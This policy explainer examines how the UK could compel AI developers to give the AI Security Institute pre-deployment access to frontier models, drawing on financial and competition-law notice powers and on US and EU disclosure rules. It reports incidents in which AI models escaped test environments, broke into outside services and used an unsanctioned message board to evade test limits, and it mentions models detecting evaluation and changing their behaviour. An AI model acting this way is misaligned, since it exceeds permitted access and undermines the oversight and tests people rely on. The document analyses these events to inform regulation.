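# Statutory notices compelling pre-deployment access to frontier AI models in the UK

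## How the UK gets to test unreleased AI models today

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests advanced AI models by agreement with the companies that make them, some of them before release. No UK statute in force gives a public body a general power to demand access to an unreleased model, and a company can refuse AISI without breaking the law. Regulators in finance, competition and online safety can already send a firm an information notice, a written legal demand for information or documents, and penalise the firm if it ignores the notice. An access notice would apply the same approach to AI models. A public body would demand access to a model in writing, and the developer (the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it) would have to provide it.

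The UK government does not yet have a statutory power to issue notices compelling developers to give it access to frontier AI models before deployment. It has a three-year-old voluntary arrangement and a long-promised bill on frontier AI. A clause on AI agents, proposed in October 2026, is easy to mistake for this power but does not provide it.

### What testers need access to

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. To make one, a developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through a program and gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the software to run them and enough computing power can use or change the model without asking the developer. Most of the leading American developers guard their weights closely. Others, many of them Chinese,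 publish theirs, and nobody can recall published copies.

Ordinary users never hold the weights. They send requests and receive answers over the internet, while the model runs on computers belonging to the developer or to a host (a cloud or data-centre company). Programs can do the same through an application programming interface, or API. A tester with API access can put many thousands of questions to a model and study the replies, but the model stays on those computers. With fine-tuning access, the tester can also train the model further on chosen examples, for instance to find out what it can do once it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Two parties can therefore agree on "access" and mean quite different things by it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box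 levels, which run roughly from inputs and outputs alone to the model's inner workings. It recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers all adopt the same scale.

An unreleased model exists in several versions. During training the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, and a later checkpoint can behave very differently from an earlier one. The developer usually then trains the model further and adds safeguards before settling on a release candidate, the version it intends to release unless problems turn up. Deployment, which means putting a model into use, may also happen twice, first inside the company (internal deployment) and then to customers or the public (external deployment). A promise of "pre-deployment access" with no further detail doesn't specify which version testers will get or which deployment their access must precede.

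### Access by agreement

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. It was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. AISI is a research organisation within government, and the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2026 that it had more than 100 technical specialists. Its staff test leading systems before and after deployment, look for weaknesses in the safeguards, and work with the companies to strengthen them, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies.

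The developer controls nearly every step. It tells AISI that a model is coming, and the two agree on which version AISI will test, how it will get access and for how long. AISI tests the model and reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and whether to release the model. The developer can also decline to take part, or give access too late for AISI to do much testing.

In practice, the large Western developers have mostly taken part. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that AISI already received pre-deployment access to recent core frontier models from developers including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Because the statement covers only "core" models, a developer could share its main model and leave out a variant without contradicting it.

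By the autumn even that access seems to have needed defending. In a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told the Commons that the government had spent several weeks working with the labs and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. AISI was by then evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan did not say what had put access in doubt, but the fact that ministers held talks to retain it suggests it was not secure. A month later Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI's way of working "has been under threat", and attributed this to its reliance on the labs' goodwill. Narayan's statement suggests that access also depends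 on the US government, and a British statute would not remove that dependence.

### The bill that has not arrived

The voluntary system dates from the first AI Safety Summit, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Developers there, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, backed a plan for governments to help test their next models before release. The plan was a political undertaking, with no penalty for failing to follow it.

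Labour promised to go further. Peter Kyle, its first technology secretary after the 2024 election, said the party would work to make the companies' commitments mandatory, as the campaign group ControlAI recalls in a briefing. The King's Speech of July 2024 then promised legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Early in 2025, in its response to an independent review called the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government also committed to making AISI a statutory body. ControlAI wants that to mean an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards, but Parliament could protect AISI's existence and independence in statute without giving it any power to make demands.

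The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepted that the UK may eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, but reported a debate over whether to create one soon or leave it to a later bill, perhaps with interim powers for secretaries of state. The paper asked ministers for a clear timeline. Ministers delayed the bill, which had still not appeared by November 2026.

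### Pressure after the OpenAI incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. According to eWeek, the models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the test infrastructure, reached the internet, and chained further vulnerabilities while looking for solutions to the test. On 6 August Meta reported a less serious case. A mistake in the set-up of a security firm's test had given one of Meta's models access to the internet, where it exploited a vulnerability in an outside service.

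Both incidents happened during testing by or on behalf of the developer. It is not clear that a power to examine models before release would have prevented either, but they made it harder to argue that the companies had the situation under control. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She described how several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had used an unsanctioned message board to get round the limits of their test. She asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering statutory requirements, and how confident it was in the companies' own pre-deployment tests.

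The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, was the obvious place to add new powers. It toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and brings data centres and managed IT providers into scope. In September ministers declined to extend it to AI developers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that they were instead exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Those powers would keep people away from dangerous systems, not give AISI access to models for testing. Members of the Lords also wanted emergency powers, including a "kill switch" to shut such systems down, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese,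 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

Narayan's speech at Imperial College London on 12 October shifted the government's position slightly. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, adding that the government would not "look to law alone". The speech opened with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which had four inspectors for thousands of mills, to argue that laws achieve little unless the state has the expertise to enforce them. Those inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, whereas AISI has the expertise but no equivalent right to access unreleased models. Narayan also advised developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control the risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI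 risks* (2026). The same announcement promised to look at strengthening the Bill against "loss of control", where autonomous systems evade human oversight.

### The clause on AI agents

A week after its promise, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment intended to help it find out how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Telecompaper also reports that secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and consultation with industry will follow. The new clause concerns loss of oversight or control of AI agents. The Lords reportedly agreed to it on 26 October.

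The reach of the power is disputed. The UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a power to regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". By this account, the government would have very broad discretion to inspect the companies, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. The government's factsheet reportedly describes a much narrower power, limited to incidents at the operators of essential and digital services that the Bill regulates.

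Smith relies on the Bill's category of critical supplier, which lets a regulator designate a company on which an essential service depends and so bring it under the rules. The government's examples, which Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* repeats, are firms that supply healthcare diagnostics to the NHS or chemicals to water companies. Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer might also count as a critical supplier, even if it only published the weights.

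The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. An enabling clause can permit broad regulations even if ministers intend narrow ones, and until the regulations exist nobody can be sure how far down the supply chain they will go. But "anywhere in the world" overstates the reach even on Smith's reasoning, because a developer abroad comes into scope only through a regulated UK service that depends on its model. The open-weight example is the weakest part of the argument, since a company that posts a file for anyone to download has no supply relationship with the power station that downloads it.

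On either account, the clause falls well short of a pre-deployment access power. The critical-supplier route applies to services already in use, and an unreleased model is not yet supplied to any hospital or power company. At most, Smith's reading could give a regulator leverage over a developer that already supplies one model and is preparing another, and the regulator would still have to tie its demand to the security of the existing service. The clause is also designed for responding to incidents, whereas AISI tests models to find dangers before an incident occurs. Finally, the Bill works through sector regulators, and AISI is not a regulator.

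The Bill was still not law by the end of November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement of 30 November, described the Bill's passage as yet to happen and announced another amendment, which would commit the government to reviewing whether its own services should come under the new rules.

### The Committee's finding and the Prime Minister's answer

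The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, made the clearest parliamentary statement of the gap. Its inquiry opened on 13 October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind had to respond immediately, and AISI appeared on the last panel of the day, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

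Five weeks later, on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but wrote that an arrangement based on consent cannot ensure that testers see a new model before its release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when a public assessment of a model's safety contradicts the company's own. It listed ten gaps in the UK's framework and made recommendations on each. "Lack of statutory powers for model access" is second on the list, which has separate entries for independent verification of safety claims, controls on internal deployment, safety evidence before release and a power to halt deployment.

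That separation matters when drafting an access notice, because a power to give testers access to a model would fill the second gap and help with the third, but would not by itself stop a release that the testers thought dangerous. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats the power to stop a release as a further power for Parliament to grant. It also conceded that most of the leading models come from firms based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

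On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the panel of select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister, and read from a letter AISI's directors had written to him the day before (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The passages he read are in the transcript (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The directors believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems. The Straits Times also reported this warning in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham added that the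 National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In the Centre's *Cyber chief*, its head had just warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement in 2027, when the UK holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The third is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, and he told Byrne that those experts might work inside the labs. The Prime Minister's Office announced that he was "offering the expertise" of AISI to companies for independent evaluation of their models, but nothing in the announcement would oblige a company to accept.

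### Whether to compel

The argument for compulsion starts from the fact that a developer can now refuse access without breaking any rule. More likely, it can limit what it gives, offering an early checkpoint instead of the release candidate, API access when the testers wanted to fine-tune, or four days when they needed three weeks. AISI has little bargaining power, because if it complains too loudly it may not get the next model. Voluntary testing also selects for the wrong companies, since those that invite scrutiny get it while a careless developer, or one racing to catch up, can decline. Byrne raised a related worry with Burnham, that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Whatever the reasons, the company under examination had a say in what the public could read. Narayan conceded to the Commons in October that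 "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of what they build.

Opponents of compulsion can argue that testers need goodwill as well as a login. Testers rely on engineers who will explain how to get the best out of an unfamiliar model, early word of upcoming releases, and frank discussion of what worried the company's own staff. A statutory notice can demand access but is much less effective at securing candour, and a company that expects a legal demand will route its answers through lawyers. Speed is also a problem, because a developer may change a release candidate days before launch, while a fair statutory process gives the recipient time to object and a route of appeal. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path, keeping the UK in touch with American and Chinese developments while calls for regulation grow louder.

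These two objections are stronger against replacing the voluntary system than against backing it with a legal power. Regulators that can issue information notices still request most of what they want informally, and the recipients know that a refusal may lead to a notice. The main disagreement is over whether the mere existence of a power to issue access notices would make developers who now cooperate more guarded. No one has tested this with AI models in the UK, so confident claims either way are guesses.

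The harder objection is that the UK depends on foreign models. Smith points out that it has no general-purpose model developer of its own and relies on American and Chinese models even to find flaws in its software. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.) A developer that dislikes a British notice could release its model late in the UK or not at all, and British hospitals and banks would then face AI-assisted attackers without the best tools for defence. The credibility of that threat depends on how much the UK market is worth to the company and what the notice requires. A company might leave over an order to hand over its weights, but it would have little reason to leave over two weeks of supervised API access on terms it already gives AISI for free.

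## Requiring documents and safety evaluations: section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act

Providing documents is less demanding for a developer than giving access to the model itself, and UK regulators have been able to require documents from financial firms for about 25 years. Section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives this power to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. A similar power over AI developers would cover the records of tests they run on their own models. AISI now sees these records only by agreement.

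### What a section 165 notice can require

Section 165, published on legislation.gov.uk as *Regulators power to require information* (2021), lets either regulator give an "authorised person" (a firm with permission to carry on regulated financial business) a written notice to provide information or produce documents. The regulator does not need to suspect the firm of breaking a rule.

The notice can name a particular item, such as the minutes of one board meeting, or describe a class, such as all minutes that mention a certain product. The Act defines "specified" only as specified in the notice, so whoever drafts the notice decides how precise the demand is. Describing a class helps a regulator that doesn't know which documents exist. The power also covers information that isn't in any document. If a firm has never recorded how many customers it turned away last year but could work it out,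 the regulator can ask for the number.

The regulator can demand only material that it "reasonably" requires for its functions under the Act. Its own belief that it needs the material isn't enough, so a firm can argue in court that a demand goes too far. The PRA can also demand what the Bank of England reasonably needs to protect financial stability. The notice must give the firm a reasonable period to respond. However, an officer with written authorisation from the regulator can demand the same kinds of material "without delay", so a firm cannot count on having weeks to prepare.

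The regulator can set reasonable requirements for the form in which a firm provides information and how the firm verifies it. In an AI case, it could require evaluation results as a data file instead of a page of charts, with a signed statement from a named executive that the file is complete.

*Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 175* (2000) lets the regulator copy any document a firm produces and require an explanation of it from the firm or from its past or present directors, employees, auditors and certain other advisers. This helps because documents often make little sense to an outsider. For example, a spreadsheet of test results might have a column headed "filtered, v3" that only the engineer who made it understands. If the firm fails to produce a document, the regulator can make it state where the document is, as far as it knows. If a third party has the document, the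 regulator can demand it from them.

Some recipients are not authorised firms, including companies in the same group as an authorised firm, its controllers, and anyone who provides a service to an insurer. In 2010 Parliament added section 165A, under which the PRA can also send a notice to a company that provides a service to any authorised firm. It can do so only if it considers that the material is, or might be, relevant to the stability of the financial system, and that the service, or its failure, would be likely to pose a serious threat to that stability. Because this power covers companies that are not authorised firms, section 165B adds safeguards. The PRA must normally warn the company in writing, give reasons and listen to its response before deciding. It also had to publish a policy on using the power, approved by the Treasury, before it could first use it.

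An AI developer that sells its model to British insurers or banks could therefore, in principle, receive one of these notices now. The demand would have to serve financial regulation, so the PRA could ask how the developer tests the security of a service that several large banks depend on, but it would struggle to justify asking whether an unreleased model can help someone design a pathogen.

Sections 165 to 165B are described here as they stood in July 2021, so anyone copying their wording into an AI bill would need to check for later amendments. More amendments may follow, since the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Impact of Financial Services and Markets Bill* lists measures in a new bill to improve the "operational effectiveness" of both regulators.

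### Reports by skilled persons

If existing documents do not answer the regulator's question, it can require a skilled person report, a new report by an independent expert. *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 166* (2000) allows this for any matter on which the regulator has required, or could require, information from the firm. The regulator can appoint the expert itself or tell the firm to commission the report from an expert the regulator has nominated or approved. The firm, and companies that provide services to it in relation to the matter, must give the expert all the help the expert reasonably needs. If they do not, the regulator can ask a court for an injunction.

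The FCA used this power in 31 cases in 2025/26, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. It appointed the expert itself in five cases and let the firm do so in the other 26. The FCA sets the scope of every review, and the firm pays for it. The 19 reviews that finished that year cost £47.6 million, an average of about £2.5 million each. Only one of the 31 new reviews was mainly about technology and information management.

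For an AI developer, the skilled person might be a company that specialises in testing models. The expert could check whether the developer's own evaluations support its conclusions, which AISI might not have the staff to do for every model. The cost would be small for any company that can afford to train a frontier model. Finding an independent expert would be harder. Eleven firms carried out the FCA's 31 reviews, but few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and those that can depend on developers for early access and sometimes for income. An AI statute modelled on section 166 would do better to have the public body appoint the expert by default.

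### What an AI statute would have to add

Section 165 works partly because other requirements keep the regulators informed about firms. A financial firm needs permission to operate, so the regulators know which firms exist and what business they do. Firms also report regularly and notify the regulator of important events. The FCA's Principle 11 requires them to be open and cooperative and to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know. The PRA has an equivalent rule, and Simmons & Simmons' *Regulatory notifications* notes that these duties extend to a firm's unregulated activities and can apply to individuals personally.

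Under the FCA's handbook, as it stood before a revision in July 2026, Principle 11 means that a firm should give the FCA reasonable access to its records and computer systems, make itself available for meetings and answer questions truthfully, fully and promptly. It must let FCA staff into its offices during business hours, sometimes without notice. It must also take reasonable steps to make its important outside suppliers cooperate, usually by requiring it in their contracts. These duties help to explain why informal requests usually work in finance. The law firm Mills & Reeve says that firms regularly hand over information that no notice compels, because withholding it might breach their other obligations.

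An AI developer in the UK has none of these obligations to AISI. If Parliament copied section 165 and replaced "authorised person" with "AI developer", the public body could demand documents but would have little idea which ones to ask for.

The statute would first have to identify the companies it covers. It could require developers to register, or define them by the computing power they use and the revenue they earn, as California and New York do. It could also follow section 165A and cover any company whose model poses a serious enough threat, but companies would argue about whether they met the test, possibly as a release date approached.

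The public body would also need statutory functions. Section 165 limits each demand to what the regulator reasonably requires for its functions, and AISI has no functions in statute. The wording of the new functions would determine what a notice could demand. A function of "assessing risks to national security from frontier models" would support a demand for tests of hacking ability, but perhaps not for records of a model encouraging users' delusions. A function of "promoting safe AI" would support almost any demand, and developers would have good reason to object to it.

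To compensate for the lack of continuous supervision, the statute could require each developer to keep an up-to-date index of its evaluations and risk assessments, including those still under way. The public body could then request particular items. A general duty of openness would help with anything missing from the index, and developers would need to extend this duty by contract to the outside companies that test their models.

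### What developers hold

A developer's evaluation results are the obvious place to start. They show how often a model succeeded at a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network. The score depends heavily on how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and how hard the engineers tried to get its best performance. Without those details, a low score could reflect either a weak model or an inadequate test.

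Raw transcripts record, step by step, what the model received and what it did. A tester can use them to see whether the model failed because it lacked the skill, because it refused, or because a software fault stopped the run. Transcripts can also show a model detecting that it is being tested and changing its behaviour in response, which a table of scores would not show. But one evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, far more than AISI's staff could read unaided. Some may also contain dangerous instructions, so the public body would need to store them securely.

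Risk assessments and safety cases contain the developer's reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The final version shows what the company decided, but earlier drafts may contain a warning that someone later softened. Drafts can also mislead, because they can include half-formed ideas and mistakes that colleagues removed for good reasons. It would therefore be sensible to limit a demand to drafts that reached decision-makers.

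Incident logs record what happened outside formal tests, such as a model used inside the company deleting files or getting round a restriction. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers use their own models heavily before release, so these logs may provide better evidence than any evaluation of how a model behaves in real work.

Dissenting views are the most sensitive material. The Commons committee heard from former employees in October, but a document demand could obtain objections from people who still work for a developer. It could also identify them to their managers, who would have to search for the objections to hand them over. A notice could reduce this risk by letting the developer's legal team send objections without names and letting staff send their own directly to the public body.

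### An illustrative schedule

A notice under such a power would probably include a schedule of what the developer had to provide. The schedule below is an illustration and does not come from any statute, bill or government proposal.

For the model named in this notice, the developer must provide the following material as it exists on the date of the notice:

1. The results of every evaluation of the model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, help create biological or chemical weapons, or evade human control, including incomplete, abandoned and repeated runs.
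2. For each evaluation, the instructions, tools, time and number of attempts that the model had, and the scoring method.
3. An index of all transcripts from those evaluations, and the full text of any transcripts that the public body selects from the index.
4. Each risk assessment and safety case for the model, with every draft that reached a person responsible for the release decision.
5. The log of incidents in which the model exceeded its permissions during training, testing or internal use.
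6. Any written objection by staff or outside evaluators to a conclusion in item 4 or to the release of the model, without names, and any reply.
7. A statement by a named director describing the search for this material and listing anything that the developer has withheld, with reasons.

By contrast, a developer could answer a notice that asks for "information about safety evaluations of the model" without disclosing important results. Suppose a developer ran a hacking test 50 times. The model succeeded in two of the 40 runs with standard settings. An engineer then gave it better tools and more time, and it succeeded in seven of the remaining ten. The developer could respond with a summary reporting a 5% success rate under standard conditions, which would be accurate and would fit the wording of the notice. The public body would not learn that the model succeeded in 70% of runs with the extra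 help, which is closer to what a determined attacker would achieve.

Item 1 of the schedule would reveal all 50 runs, and item 2 would explain the difference between the two sets. Item 3 keeps the volume of transcripts manageable and prevents the developer from choosing which ones the public body reads. The phrase "as it exists on the date of the notice" stops the developer from tidying the documents before sending them.

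Section 165 leaves this detail to the notice, so none of it has to be in the Act. This approach suits AI because the important tests change every few months. But flexible wording helps only if the people drafting notices know what developers' records look like. AISI's staff know this, so they would need to help draft the notices even if Parliament gave the power to issue them to another body.

### What California, New York and the EU require

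Other governments already require some disclosure from AI developers, mostly as summaries. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Roughly every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

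The developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full version for five years, but SB 53 itself gives officials no power to demand that version. The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them reasonably and in good faith. A selective summary like the one in the hacking example might break that rule, but the state would struggle to tell without the underlying results.

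The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires much the same published report and quarterly summary. It also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its identity, ownership and contacts. The transparency duties take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. The state has already opened registration, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois's own law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

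New York's new office could eventually ask for more than summaries. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the office can make rules that add reporting or publication requirements. Such a rule would normally apply to all developers, whereas a regulator can use a section 165 notice to ask one company about one worrying result.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks for more detailed evidence. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report on each model that poses "systemic risk". The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgement. It must also include evaluation results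 and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Separately, the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and further information from developers. Of these powers, this is the closest to section 165.

| Law or code | What the developer hands over | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Summaries of risk assessments and results | The public | At or before release |
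| | Summaries of assessments of internal use | Office of Emergency Services | About every three months |
| | Reports of critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Summaries of risk assessments and results | The public | At or before release |
| | Summaries of assessments of internal use | Office in the Department of Financial Services | About every three months |
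| | Reports of critical safety incidents | The same office | Within 72 hours of establishing or reasonably believing that one occurred |
| EU code of practice | Model Report with reasoning, results and sample transcripts | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |

A UK power to demand documents could build on these duties, because any developer that complies with them has already written much of what a notice would require. Such a developer could not easily argue that the request was impractical, but it might still object to handing over the raw results behind its summaries, which neither American law requires.

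### Would compulsion discourage honest testing?

A developer that expects to hand over its records may create fewer of them. Engineers might discuss an alarming result by phone instead of in writing, and managers might cancel a test whose result could look bad. The documents the public body could demand would then be less informative, and the company would know less about its own model. The American laws carry a similar risk, because they require a summary of "any assessment" of internal use, and a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise.

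One reply is that a law can require developers to run certain tests and record the results, as well as disclose existing information. SB 53 partly does this. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and they face a civil penalty if they don't follow it. But each developer writes its own framework, so it can commit to very little. A UK statute could instead set minimum tests for each type of risk and require developers to keep the full records for several years.

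Mandatory tests would not remove the problem, because a developer that would prefer not to discover a dangerous ability can run them with poor tools and too few attempts. Requiring developers to disclose the test settings would expose the crudest cases, but no statute can make engineers want to look beyond the required tests. Exploratory work, in which someone tries an odd idea and finds something nobody was looking for, is probably the easiest to discourage. Parliament could protect some of this work by keeping the records confidential and by penalising developers for hiding bad results, but never merely for finding them.

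Keeping fewer records would also give a developer less protection than it might expect. A power modelled on section 165 would cover information as well as documents, so the public body could ask what a test had found even if nobody had written a report. It could also require the engineers to explain any existing records. If those records were too sparse to support a decision to release the model, it could order a skilled person report at the developer's expense.

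## CMA information notices and AI developers

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law across almost the whole economy. It can send an information notice to "any person", including an AI developer, a host or a customer of either, whereas the financial regulators can mostly send notices only to financial firms and connected companies. But the CMA can only require material it needs for its own work, which does not include finding out whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon.

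### The three routes

The CMA's oldest route to information is for suspected breaches of competition law. Under section 25 of the Competition Act 1998, it can open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect an anti-competitive agreement or an abuse of a dominant position. Section 26 then lets it demand documents and information it considers relevant, including from people and companies not under suspicion. If the CMA suspected two developers of fixing the price of API access, it could demand emails from the developers and invoices from their customers. It could also require current and former staff to explain a document.

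The Enterprise Act 2002 lets the CMA issue information notices about mergers and about problems that affect a whole market. Section 109, in *Part 3 Mergers*, applies when the CMA has referred a merger for in-depth investigation or might do so, so it can issue notices while still deciding whether a deal counts as a merger. *Enterprise Act 2002, Section 174* (2002) gives it a similar power for markets once it has published a market study notice or is at least considering a full market investigation. The CMA cannot use either section to force anyone to hand over material that a civil court could not. Parliament has amended both sections since 2002, and witnesses under section 174 have been able to give evidence remotely since January 2025.

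The newest route is section 69 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. It is part of a regime that began in January 2025 and covers the largest technology firms. The CMA can use it to carry out any of its "digital markets functions", or to decide whether to do so, without needing to suspect a breach.

| Power | What must come first | Who can receive a notice | What the CMA must put in the notice |
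|---|---|---|---|
| Section 26, Competition Act 1998 | An investigation into a suspected infringement | Any person | The subject matter and purpose of the investigation, and the possible consequences of not complying |
| Section 109, Enterprise Act 2002 | An actual or possible merger reference, or certain public interest cases | Any person, for evidence and documents; any business, for other information | The permitted purpose, the CMA function it serves, and the possible consequences of not complying |
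| Section 174, Enterprise Act 2002 | A market study notice, or an actual or possible market investigation reference | As for section 109 | As for section 109 |
| Section 69, Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (as enacted) | No investigation, but the information must be relevant to a digital markets function | Any person | When, where and in what form to provide the information, and the possible consequences of not complying |

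The 2024 Act also specifies when the CMA can send the older notices abroad. McQuail, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, say this was in dispute at the time because two overseas companies, BMW and Volkswagen, had challenged section 26 notices in court.

### Strategic market status

Most of the duties in the digital markets regime fall on firms with strategic market status. Under section 2 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA can designate a firm only for a particular digital activity linked to the UK. The firm must have "substantial and entrenched market power" and "a position of strategic significance" in that activity. It must also have a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA must investigate before it designates a firm, normally for up to nine months.

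None of this measures how dangerous a model is. A start-up with a few hundred staff could have no market power and still train a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks.

A firm does not need strategic market status to receive a section 69 notice. The CMA can require any firm to provide information, generate information it does not yet have, keep records it would otherwise delete, or carry out a demonstration or test. It can also interview anyone in the UK who has information relevant to a digital markets investigation. It can require a skilled person report only from a designated firm, a firm it is investigating for designation, or a firm it suspects of breaching the regime. It can require only designated firms and those suspected of a breach to name a senior manager responsible for compliance. It can also require these firms to let its staff in to watch them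 comply, but only after they have failed to comply with an information notice or to help a skilled person.

The CMA had made three designations by early December 2026, all in October 2025. The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft* lists them as Google's search business, Apple's mobile business and Google's mobile business. Only Google clearly develops frontier models. Apple also trains models, but they are not among the most capable.

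Google's search designation covers AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above its search results) and AI Mode (a chat-like version of search). The CMA left out the Gemini assistant, Google's rival to ChatGPT, but said it would keep that decision under review. The exclusion gives Gemini more protection from conduct rules than from information requests. Section 69 covers information that helps the CMA decide whether to use its powers, so the CMA could ask Google how many people use Gemini and how the next version will work with search.

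The CMA may designate Microsoft next. Its *Notice under section 11(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 14 May 2026, opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, including the question of how far to cover Copilot, the company's AI assistant. In October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reported that the CMA also planned to examine whether other AI providers can compete fairly with Copilot. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). The CMA has not designated OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

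Those three could still receive information notices from the CMA in its Microsoft case. The case timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) includes notices to "other key market participants" as well as to Microsoft, and the CMA counts customers and rival providers among those participants. An AI company that sells tools to office workers would be an obvious recipient.

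### What the CMA has asked about AI so far

In May 2023, the CMA began looking at foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It published a first report that September and an update in April 2024, which found more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few technology companies. These reviews were not formal market studies, so the CMA could not use section 174. It relied on public material and what companies agreed to tell it, much as AISI does.

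It then looked at whether some of those partnerships were really mergers, a question on which section 109 does allow compulsory notices. All three of the best-known inquiries ended without a full merger investigation:

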